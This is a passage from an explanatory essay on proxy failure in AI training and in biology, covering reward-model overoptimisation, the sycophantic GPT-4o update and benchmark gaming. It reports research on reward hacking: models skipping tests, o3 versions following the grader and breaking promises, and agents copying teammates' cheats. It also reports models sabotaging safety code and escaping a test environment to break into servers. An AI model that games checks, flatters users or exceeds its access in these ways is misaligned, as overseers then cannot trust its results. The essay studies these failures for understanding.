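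Gao and colleagues used two methods of optimisation. In *best-of-n*, the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The other method was reinforcement learning. The gain in the large model's score followed a different formula for each:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

Here d measures how far optimisation has moved the distribution of answers from where it started. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and β reflects how quickly the benefit erodes. Each method has its own values for both. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the second at d = e^(α/β − 1).

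For best-of-n, d² equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, so we can work out how many answers it takes to reach the peak. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Answers to choose from | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from 100. This could not happen under the assumptions of the correlation example. Best-of-n also doesn't change the policy, so the result can get worse without any part of the system learning to exploit the reward model. A large enough set of answers will contain some that the reward model scores far too highly, and best-of-n will pick one of them.

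Larger reward models and more training comparisons improved the results. But the experiment measured how far one reward model diverged from another, so it left out any error in the human judgements. The models were also small by current standards.

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that methods which train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, also overoptimise. The same year, Thomas Kwa and colleagues proved that if a reward model's errors are extreme enough, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high score without really improving, even while staying close to its starting point. They did not find errors that extreme in the reward models they tested.

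Human judges can fail too. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training a model on human feedback did not make it better at answering difficult questions about a text. But people with limited time to check its answers accepted wrong ones more often, by about 24 percentage points. A more accurate reward model would not have solved this problem, because the people it imitates were also wrong.

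### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too *sycophantic*, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the model flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. This mattered because many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

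OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe, helpful and consistent with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

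This could happen without any signal becoming less accurate. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If user feedback counts for a fifth of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If it counts for half, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.5 to 6.5. The ranking reverses when the weight on user feedback passes one third.

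Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable evaluations and A/B test results and launched the model.

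The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward signal because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. If users press thumbs-up for flattery, that bias raises both the reward in training and the test result. The expert testers' unease was valuable because it came from a different source.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI has not published an experiment that removes the changes one at a time, so it is uncertain how much the thumbs-up signal contributed.

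The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so the failure occurred further down the chain. OpenAI is more explicit in the October 2026 version, warning that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails where people most need its abilities (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). But clearer wording will help only if training gives it enough weight against signals of immediate approval.

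### When a policy follows the grader

A model can also learn about the process that scores it. During training, some recent models have reasoned about what a hypothetical *grader* (whatever scores the output) would probably check, and tailored their answers accordingly. This makes proxy failure harder to detect, because a model that pursues a high score behaves just like one that pursues the developers' aims when the grader rewards what the developers want.

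Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models had learned about the grader. The team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, used four versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run. None had received safety training.

The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code, while users preferred double ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The two styles work equally well, so any difference in how the copies wrote code showed whose preference they followed. The team repeated this with two other coding choices and with other authorities in place of users, including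 OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law.

Later versions followed the grader more than earlier ones did, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. When the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later versions were simply better at absorbing the documents. However, the trend was clear on only two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

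The team then tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. In one condition, the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and that leaders wanted honesty. The other condition reversed these preferences.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise when grader rewarded finishing | Broke promise when grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
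|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise at nearly the same high rate before it saw any documents. The drop to 9 per cent is therefore more revealing, because it shows that the model could keep its promise and usually did when the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty. The difference was also large in a second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator.

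Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular authority. It usually identified the right authority, but a model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They also tested a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. On one coding choice, it shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

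The study provides causal evidence that a proxy can become the goal of the level below inside a single model. The late version often did what the grader rewarded rather than what the documents said OpenAI's leaders wanted. The study doesn't establish how the released o3 behaves, because later safety training may have changed it.

### Is there a cascade?

In John and colleagues' proxy cascade, selection at the top limits failure at lower levels. An AI company faces selection from customers, who can switch to a rival, and from governments. The company in turn selects which models to release.

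The withdrawal of the GPT-4o update looks like a cascade. A failure in the reward signals showed up in the product, and OpenAI reversed the update and promised to treat similar problems as reasons to block a launch. But the correction came after release, and the favourable user test had helped cause the mistake. If customers prefer flattery, competition for customers will reward it, just as competition between garages in New York led to more lenient emissions tests.

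Selection by release is also infrequent. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, whereas reinforcement learning selects among answers throughout every training run. Developers also accept or reject each new model as a whole, so a small fault can remain in a model that is otherwise better than its predecessor.

Reward-seeking is a harder problem because it may not lower any score that the company sees. Two models can do equally well in testing even if one follows the developers' intentions and the other only tries to satisfy the grader. The cascade requires failures at lower levels to reduce success at the top, but reward-seeking might do that only after release, when the model detects no grader.

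The written principles cannot apply this pressure on their own. Anthropic treats its constitution as the final authority on how Claude should behave, but someone still has to notice when Claude departs from it. OpenAI treats training that conflicts with the Spec as a serious bug, and fixes it by changing either the model's behaviour or the Spec. Changing the Spec is sometimes right, because the document is only a proxy for what the company intends, but it could also let the company resolve a failure by lowering the standard. Publishing the Spec makes this harder to do unnoticed, since outsiders can compare versions and test models against them.

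Selection at the top therefore seems most likely to correct failures that users notice and dislike. Developers themselves have to find the failures that please users or that appear only when no grader is present. They can retrain the reward model on new ratings of the policy's latest answers, but this will help only if the judges can recognise what is wrong.

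## Repeated repair of rewards and benchmarks in AI

AI developers keep revising the measures they use to train and test models. They retrain reward models, fix training tasks that models have learned to cheat on, and replace *benchmarks*, the standard problem sets used to compare models. As with academic metrics, these revisions form a proxy treadmill only if they respond to exploitation and agents then exploit the new measure too. The evidence for this differs among the three kinds of revision.

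| What developers revise | Agents | Proxy | Usual reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Candidate policies | Reward model's score | The policy now writes answers unlike those the reward model learned from |
| Training environment | Candidate policies | Passing automatic checks | Policies pass without doing the task |
| Benchmark | Models and the companies that enter them | Score or rank | Models have solved it, or someone has gamed or leaked it |

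### Retraining the reward model

Overoptimisation happens partly because a reward model learns from an earlier policy's answers. Training changes those answers, and the reward model may score the new ones inaccurately. Developers can collect fresh judgements on the latest answers, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tests whether repeating this cycle eliminates overoptimisation or only delays it.

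Like Gao and colleagues, the researchers used a large reward model in place of human judges. It had 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), compared with 410 million for the policy and 70 or 160 million for the reward models in training. In each round, the large model compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. They ran four rounds of each method, nearly always with eight random seeds.

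In the first round, the judge's scores rose and then collapsed, falling below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. When the researchers restarted the policy from its original state each round, the scores stayed positive in later rounds even at that distance, and the gap between the reward model and the judge narrowed. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every method.

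Training each reward model on the comparisons from every round so far worked better than using only the latest comparisons or a sample that kept the total constant. Social networks similarly keep their old tests for bots when they add new ones, so that closing one loophole doesn't reopen another. In this experiment the old comparisons also stayed correct because the judge never changed, whereas a peahen's leftover preference is for a trait that is no longer informative.

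The policy's starting point mattered even more.

| Where each round's policy started | Result over four rounds |
|---|---|
| The original policy, before any reward training | The most robust method |
| A blend of the last round's starting point and its result | Steady improvement on average, but badly overoptimised runs did not recover |
| The last round's final policy | Overoptimised again in round two, and average quality stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four |

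Successive rounds therefore converged on the judge when the policy started afresh, which is the opposite of an arms race. Animals never start afresh, because they inherit whatever tricks their ancestors evolved, so the last row of the table is the closest to biology. It also had the worst results. Even there, the policy may not have been finding a new exploit each round. Wolf and colleagues attribute its failure to recover partly to long optimisation, which had left its answers too uniform to improve.

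The judge was also right by definition. If human judges were mistaken, more rounds would bring the policy closer to their mistake.

### Ensembles of reward models

Developers can also make a reward harder to exploit by training several reward models and combining their scores. If the models make different mistakes, an answer that scores too high on one may not score too high on the others. The method of combining the scores matters, as this invented example shows.

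| Answer | Three reward models' scores | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 6, 7, 6 | 6.3 | 6 |
| Exploits two of the models | 10, 9, 2 | 7.0 | 2 |

When one reward model in an ensemble wrongly gives an exploit a very high score, averaging the models' scores can rank the exploit above a sound answer. Using the lowest score can prevent this. Thomas Coste and colleagues compared ways of combining scores in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Cautious rules, which use the lowest score or penalise disagreement between models, reduced overoptimisation. In reinforcement learning, eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original policy. Simple averaging could still lead to overoptimisation when some training labels were wrong.

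An ensemble takes more computation than a single reward model because every member has to score every answer. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested a version that uses less computation, in which three scoring components share one network. It reached about the same quality as three separate reward models.

Neither version helps when all the members share a mistake. If the third model in the example had also given the exploit a 9, every rule would have picked it. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensemble members do share mistakes in practice, and that ensembles reduce reward hacking (exploiting the reward) without eliminating it. Wolf and colleagues combined reward models from successive rounds. With the smaller reward models, averaging the scores was not significantly better than using the newest model alone. With the larger ones, using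 either the average or the lowest score did almost as well as pooling all the comparisons.

### Patching training environments

Much recent reinforcement learning takes place in *environments*, which are tasks with automatic checks. For example, a coding environment might give a model a program to fix and reward the model if the program passes a set of tests. The model can earn the reward by fixing the program or by getting around the tests.

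In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described two such exploits by a reasoning model they were training. The model had learned to end a program before all the tests ran, and to make the testing software skip tests. Both tricks worked across many environments, and the developers changed the environments to block them. Repairs can apparently make a known form of cheating much rarer. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that, on average across its evaluations, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote code tailored to particular tests 67 and 69 per cent less often, respectively, than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

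New models still found ways to cheat. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had tried to cheat in under 1 per cent of its runs on a broad set of software tasks, but in about 30 per cent of its runs on a set of research-engineering tasks. METR noted that models could see all the scoring code in the research tasks. A low rate of cheating on one set of tasks is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low on another.

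Leaving an exploit open can also cause harm outside the environment that contains it. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model which learned to cheat in real coding environments later misbehaved in unrelated tests. In one, it sabotaged code for safety research 12 per cent of the time. The researchers had given the model documents describing the exploits, so the study doesn't show how often a model would discover them unaided.

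Monitoring is no permanent solution, because training a model against a monitor can make the monitor less reliable.

These reports establish that developers patch environments because models exploit them, and that the exploitation continues. They don't give a dated history of one environment through several patches, as the collection of eggs from Zambia does for its subject. Experiments in digital evolution, where small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete, provide a clearer sequence. One went through two full rounds of repair and exploitation. Researchers wanted to ban mutations that made programs replicate faster, so the system paused after each mutation, tested the mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it replicated too quickly. Programs evolved that detected the test environment and stopped replicating there. The researchers removed the cues those programs used, and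 programs then evolved that stopped replicating at random, so that some passed by chance.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Patching environments one at a time removes the tricks specific to each one, but it may be less effective against a model that has learned a general strategy of working out what the grader will check. How common this strategy becomes depends on what training rewards it for, and researchers have begun to treat its spread as a selection problem.

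*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes a population. If offspring inherit a trait unchanged, then

change in the trait's average = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄

Here z is the trait, w is reproductive success, w̄ is its average, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when z and w tend to rise together. In training, reward takes the place of reproductive success. Suppose half of a model's answers contain a certain phrase, and that those answers earn an average reward of 1.2 while the rest earn 0.8. If answers became more common in proportion to their reward, the phrase would go from 50 to 60 per cent of answers in one step, even if the phrase itself had no effect on the reward. The paper calls this *hitchhiking* and distinguishes it from reward hacking, because the reward need not target the trait. The spread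 of an unwanted habit during training therefore doesn't prove that a model has found an exploit.

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a more general framework in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. The framework, called *trait selection decomposition*, is a way to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

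A simplified calculation shows why training in varied environments could matter. Suppose a model can use either a local trick, which works in only one environment, or a general strategy, which works in all of them. Each success makes a strategy 10% stronger, and the budget allows 100 successes for a strategy that works everywhere. The general strategy starts out a thousandth as strong as each local trick. Dividing the budget among more environments gives each local trick less practice, but the general strategy still gets all 100 successes.

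| Environments | Growth of each local trick | Growth of general strategy | Final strength, general to local |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13,781 times | 13,781 times | 1 to 1,000 |
| 2 | 117 times | 13,781 times | 1 to 9 |
| 5 | 6.7 times | 13,781 times | 2 to 1 |
| 10 | 2.6 times | 13,781 times | 5 to 1 |

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a separate toy model, in which enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

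The calculation assumes that the general strategy transfers perfectly between environments and that local tricks don't transfer at all. It also leaves out honest work, which is just as general. A model that tries to do what the user asked can succeed in every environment with sound checks, so variety alone gives reward-seeking no advantage over honest work. Reward-seeking gains an advantage where the checks reward something other than what the user asked for. If this is right, adding hundreds of poorly checked environments could make the problem worse, while fixing the checks would still help.

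The evidence so far that reinforcement learning makes models seek reward is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that later versions of o3 followed the grader's preferences more than earlier ones did. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, which has public versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One replication on a different model can't overturn the original result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seekers. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is only one of several motivations that would do well in training, and that it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

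### Cheating that spreads between agents

An exploit can also spread without training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on AI agents (models that use tools to carry out a task). Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task, so an agent that passed the faulty test had almost certainly cheated.

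In many of the experiments, agents could read a record of the code their teammates had submitted. An automatic check labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. The results below are for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and come from several experiments.

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Record contained only honest work | 4% |
| Record contained a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
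| Record contained a cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Agents could start cheating without a teammate. Among agents with an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when not told. This told them what the check would reward without giving them a new method.

Rejecting a cheat only weakly deterred other agents from copying it. In one experiment, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when a line stated that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised it. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. John and colleagues' account, in which pressure on a proxy comes from feedback to agents, does not easily explain this, because a rejected cheat had earned nothing. Vaid suggests that agents can also learn from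 the record how to cheat. Honest code always failed the faulty test, and the teammate's cheat was an example of code that passed.

After an honest agent gave a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record hadn't yet labelled the cheat, compared with 82 per cent if the cheat was already recorded as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests.

Another experiment placed a single cheating agent in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours. The share that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over the next three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the others 2 per cent. In nature, an exploit such as extra copies of a hormone gene takes many generations to spread this far.

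Cheating spread between agents more readily than it carried over to new problems. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, against 32 per cent of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figure was 39 per cent. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The experiments used one kind of programming task. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so they show how cheating spreads better than how often it starts.

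### Benchmarks that models have solved

Developers also replace benchmarks, often because the tasks have become too easy for new models rather than because of proxy failure. The research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024, when leading models solved fewer than 2 per cent of them. By September 2026 models had reached 94 per cent, according to the writer Benjamin Todd. METR also needed harder tasks, and in November 2026 it reported that public models could complete half of the new ones that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

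A benchmark on which every leading model scores near the maximum can no longer rank them, much as an A no longer distinguishes Harvard's best students. But if the models really can solve the problems, the scores are accurate, and a harder benchmark extends the range of ability measured rather than correcting a faulty measure.

High scores can also come from *leakage*, which occurs when test questions or answers get into a model's training data. To tell leakage from improvement, researchers can write new problems of the same kind, as Hugh Zhang and colleagues did in 2024 for a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly learned the old test. The leading models scored about the same on both sets. To check for leakage, Epoch AI has also withheld some FrontierMath problems from OpenAI, which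 funded the benchmark and has access to many of the others.

### Benchmarks that companies have gamed

Chatbot Arena ranks models by popular vote. A user enters a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the user picks the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

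This practice would inflate scores even if all the versions were equally good. Suppose chance moves each version's score up or down, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of 27 scores will then be about 20 points too high on average, a regressional failure that a company avoids if it tests only one version.

The companies also had unequal access to data. Google received an estimated 19.2 per cent of all Arena data, and OpenAI 20.4 per cent. In the paper's experiments, training on even limited additional Arena data produced a relative improvement of up to 112 per cent on a test drawn from the same kind of prompts. This training makes a model better at pleasing Arena users but may not improve it at other things.

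The Arena has revised its measure more than once. In 2024 it began publishing rankings that adjust for an answer's length and formatting, because voters tended to favour long, heavily formatted answers. In April 2025 the Llama 4 entry near the top of the ranking turned out to be an experimental version tuned for conversation rather than the model Meta had released. The Arena then changed its rules for entrants. These revisions are closer to a proxy treadmill than anything in the research on retrained reward models, although nobody has shown that each one restored the ranking's accuracy before companies found a new way to exploit it.

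Models can also game a benchmark without help from the company that enters them. In July 2026, two OpenAI models being tested on their hacking ability escaped the test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the solution to one of the problems. OpenAI had removed their usual safeguards for the test. A score obtained this way may still reflect considerable hacking ability, but it does not measure whether the models could solve the problem they were given.

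### Foresight, rollback and redesign

A developer can return a policy to an earlier state, as in the most successful version of Wolf and colleagues' experiment, whereas a prinia cannot return cuckoo finches to the eggs they laid in 1970. OpenAI did something similar when it withdrew the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. Resetting a policy discards anything useful it had learned along with the exploits, and Wolf and colleagues note that it limits how far optimisation can go. It also doesn't remove examples of cheating that have already reached a shared record or a future training set.

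Developers can also look for exploits before any model finds them, for instance by paying people to attack a new environment. Evolution can't do this, because a mother's body can't respond to a hormone that no embryo has yet produced. And developers can redesign a measure completely, while natural selection has to modify what already exists and keep every intermediate version working. For example, they could replace visible tests with hidden ones in an afternoon.

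These advantages are greatest when a company trains its own model, because it controls both the measure and the model. The organisers of a public benchmark control only the measure. They can change the rules or disqualify an entry, but Meta and OpenAI would still know which kinds of answers win votes.

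## What slows or stops proxy arms races

A company that trains its own model can remove exploits by restoring an earlier version. Most regulators can't do this, so they need ways to make exploits rarer or less rewarding. Costly signals, index signals, selection at the top of a proxy chain and weak incentives can help. Punishing cheats, sharing goals, limiting competition, hiding the criteria and using several proxies can also help, but each of these can fail.

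### Enforcement against cheats

Sexual reproduction gives genes an opportunity to cheat. Most organisms carry two copies of each gene, and meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, normally gives both copies an equal chance of reaching each offspring. A gene can then spread by natural selection only if it helps its carriers survive or reproduce. A *meiotic driver* gets around this, for example by destroying sperm that carry the rival copy. In the simplest model, a rare driver spreads if

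2k(1 − s) > 1

Here k is the share of a carrier's offspring that inherit the driver, and s is the fraction by which the driver reduces the carrier's number of offspring. With fair meiosis k is 0.5, so any harm stops the gene from spreading. A driver that reaches 90 per cent of offspring can spread even if it reduces its carriers' number of offspring by up to 44 per cent.

*Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation* (Ågren, Davies and Foster, 2019) argues that cooperation at every level of life relies on mechanisms that suppress such cheating. Genes elsewhere in the genome suffer from the harm a driver does but gain nothing from its spread, so selection favours any that disable it.

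Enforcement can evolve quickly. American fruit flies took less than 40 years to evolve a way to silence the P element, a piece of DNA that copies itself around their genome. In a butterfly called the great eggfly, *Wolbachia* bacteria can kill so many male eggs that only a few per cent of adults are male, but a gene that protects males can spread within a few generations. The plant *Arabis alpina*, by contrast, seems to have lost control of one kind of self-copying DNA, which now takes up more space than the entire genome of related species.

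Enforcement is weakest against cheating that does little harm, because a suppressor spreads only if it helps its carriers more than it harms them. Scientists who design artificial drivers, for instance to stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria, have to plan for suppressors. Ågren and colleagues think such drivers are most likely to last if they barely harm the mosquito or if suppressors can't easily evolve. Effective enforcement is also easy to overlook. Biologists often discover a driver only when they cross two populations and some of the offspring inherit the driver without its suppressor.

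People also punish cheats, but punishment can be too weak or can provoke retaliation. *Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which group members could transfer their power to punish to someone else. Free riding persisted in groups whose members all kept their own power, but groups that could transfer it sustained cooperation, because cooperative people who didn't punish gave their power to people who would.

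Anyone strong enough to punish cheats may also be strong enough to rob everyone else. *Emergence of specialized third-party enforcement* (Mohlin, Rigos and Weidenholzer, 2023) presents a model in which enforcers have reputations and punish one another for neglecting their duties. Research metrics have no such system. Thomson Reuters could suspend a journal for manipulating citations, but the universities that relied on impact factors had little reason to check how well it policed journals.

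### Shared interests

In a commentary on John and colleagues' article, Bruce Burns asks why mental shortcuts don't become less reliable with use, as metrics do. People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Heavy media coverage, for instance, can make this misleading, but a person's memory has no competing goal that would make the shortcut worse the more they rely on it. Burns also describes a rule for deciding how to treat heart attack patients using at most three yes-or-no questions. It can work because doctors and hospitals both want patients to survive. Burns concludes that aligning goals may sometimes work better for regulators than looking for a better proxy.

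Tomer Ullman and Sophie Bridgers discuss people who understand a request but pretend not to. When a parent says to put the tablet down, a child may set it on a table and keep watching. Adding conditions to the request gives the child more wording to exploit. Ullman and Bridgers recommend appealing to what both people already understand, for example by adding "you know what I mean". They note that this wouldn't help with a machine that only optimises the formula it receives.

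Some evidence suggests that people cheat less when they accept the rules. In another commentary, José-Miguel Fernández-Dols describes an experiment in which participants could earn money by lying about a coin toss. They lied when the instructions seemed arbitrary, but not when the instructions were clear and the procedure was fair.

Honeybees show that a group can share an interest in a rule even when its members are rivals. Workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which become males. A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 0.25. If the queen has mated with n males that father equal numbers of workers, a worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons is

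1/8 + 1/(4n)

When a honeybee queen mates with one male, her workers' relatedness is 0.375 to each other's sons and 0.25 to the queen's, so they should prefer each other's sons. With ten fathers, their average relatedness to each other's sons falls to 0.15, and they should prefer the queen's. Honeybee queens do mate with many males, and workers prevent one another from reproducing. Ågren and colleagues describe the result as one of the most conflict-free societies known.

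Shared interests can also break down. The cells of a body start with the same genes, but mutations can produce cancer cells that multiply at the body's expense. Animals therefore need enforcement too. Elephants have several copies of a gene that suppresses tumours, and their cells are much more likely than human cells to self-destruct after DNA damage.

Among people, using a proxy can weaken a shared interest. John and colleagues warn that rewarding doctors or scientists by numbers can demotivate them, because it implies that they wouldn't otherwise try to do good work. But John and colleagues accept that some jobs have no intrinsic appeal, so employers have to offer rewards and deal with the gaming that follows.

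### Agreements that limit competition

Competitors can also agree to limit what they do to win. John and colleagues give the example of athletes' organisations that ban doping. Suppose two equally good athletes compete for a prize worth 10. Doping harms the user's health, which lowers their payoff by 3, but an athlete who dopes always beats one who doesn't. The table shows an athlete's average payoff.

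| | Rival stays clean | Rival dopes |
|---|---|---|
| Stay clean | 5 | 0 |
| Dope | 7 | 2 |

Doping raises an athlete's payoff by 2 whatever the rival does, so both athletes dope and get 2 each, although each would get 5 if neither doped. A ban can prevent this if the expected penalty is more than 2. For example, a penalty of 20 is enough if tests catch more than one in ten dopers, even if those caught keep the prize. Newborn opossums have a similar problem with their forearms, which take a lot of resources to grow, but they can't negotiate a limit.

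The closest biological equivalent may be the inheritance of mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy and have their own genes. If an embryo received mitochondria from both parents, the two lineages could compete to multiply inside its cells, at the embryo's expense. In most species, only one parent passes them on. Ågren and colleagues' model suggests that this pattern could have evolved to control selfish mitochondria, although other factors may have contributed.

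A limit on one kind of competition can redirect it. Plants usually inherit mitochondria from the mother, so mitochondrial genes gain nothing from pollen, and in several species they make plants male-sterile. A doping ban encourages athletes to find drugs that tests miss. American officials learned about the steroid THG in 2003 only because a coach sent them a syringe of it. To work, a limit also has to cover most competitors, and Princeton's target for A grades did not.

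### Hidden or unpredictable criteria

David Haig, who proposed the treadmill with McCoy, argues in a commentary that people may try harder to do excellent work if they don't know how others will judge it. Haig's weaker students want detailed grading rubrics, which make it easier to earn marks without doing better work.

*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) presents a mathematical model of opaque incentives. In the model, an employee does two tasks, and only the employee knows which is easier. If they know how much each task pays, they have a reason to concentrate on the easy one, but an opaque scheme leaves them uncertain about which task will pay more.

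Suppose an employee has ten hours and can complete one report or 0.8 of an inspection per hour. If each report and each inspection pays 10, writing only reports earns 100 and doing only inspections earns 80, so the employee writes only reports. Now suppose the employer will toss a coin after the work is done to decide whether to pay 20 per report and nothing for inspections, or 20 per inspection and nothing for reports. Writing only reports earns either 200 or nothing, an average of 100. Splitting the time equally earns either 100 or 80, an average of 90. An employee who dislikes risk may accept the lower average and do both tasks.

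An opaque pay scheme works only if the employee dislikes risk. Because it makes their pay less certain, the employer may have to pay more to keep them. Even so, Ederer and colleagues find that opaque schemes outperform transparent ones in some environments.

Secrecy can also make decisions less fair. Haig points out that clear criteria make it easier for agents to cheat but harder for regulators to make corrupt choices. Manheim expects that academics seeking tenure would distort metrics less if they didn't know which ones the committee would use, but notes that secrecy can reduce trust and that the law sometimes requires transparency. Applicants may also be able to work out the criteria from past decisions.

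Because prinias lay varied eggs, cuckoo finches also can't predict which eggs a host will accept, unless the finches learn to choose nests where their own eggs will match.

### Several proxies at once

Several proxies may be harder to fake than one. In the earlier model, in which a score is the sum of quality and gaming skill, quality accounted for 20 per cent of the variance in scores when gaming skill had four times the variance of quality. Averaging four such scores raises quality's share to 50 per cent if skill at gaming one is unrelated to skill at gaming the others. If the same trick works on all four, the share stays at 20 per cent.

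Heather Browning and Walter Veit think a few well-chosen proxies can end the treadmill. Their field, animal welfare science, relied heavily on signs of stress such as heart rate and hormone levels, partly because these seemed more objective than claims about feelings. As a result, researchers neglected whether animals had good experiences. Browning and Veit recommend measures that cover different aspects of welfare, and they expect the set to stabilise because the measures together would be causally tied to welfare.

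Adding more measures would help with open failure, where the old measures left something out. It is less certain to prevent closed failure. For instance, a farm could breed animals that produce less of a stress hormone but are no happier. More measures will prevent this only if at least some of them are hard to improve without improving the animals' lives.

Zeb Kurth-Nelson and colleagues argue that proxies should be diverse and keep changing. They think an animal does best when it balances goals such as eating, drinking and mating, which separate brain circuits drive, and they describe addiction as getting stuck on one goal. They also cite evidence that groups solve problems better if members work alone before combining their solutions, because constant communication makes everyone think alike.

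John and colleagues reply that combining proxies doesn't remove the risk of failure. A regulator that chooses consistently is in effect ranking the options on a single score, however many measures it uses, and agents can optimise that score. John and colleagues accept that more measures can slow the process, because the strengths of some may make up for the weaknesses of others.

They also concede that the argument doesn't apply if the regulator's goals are inconsistent, as can happen when a university compares candidates in pairs and prefers whoever is better on at least two of three measures.

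| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Ana | Ben | Carla |
| Research | Ben | Carla | Ana |
| Public engagement | Carla | Ana | Ben |

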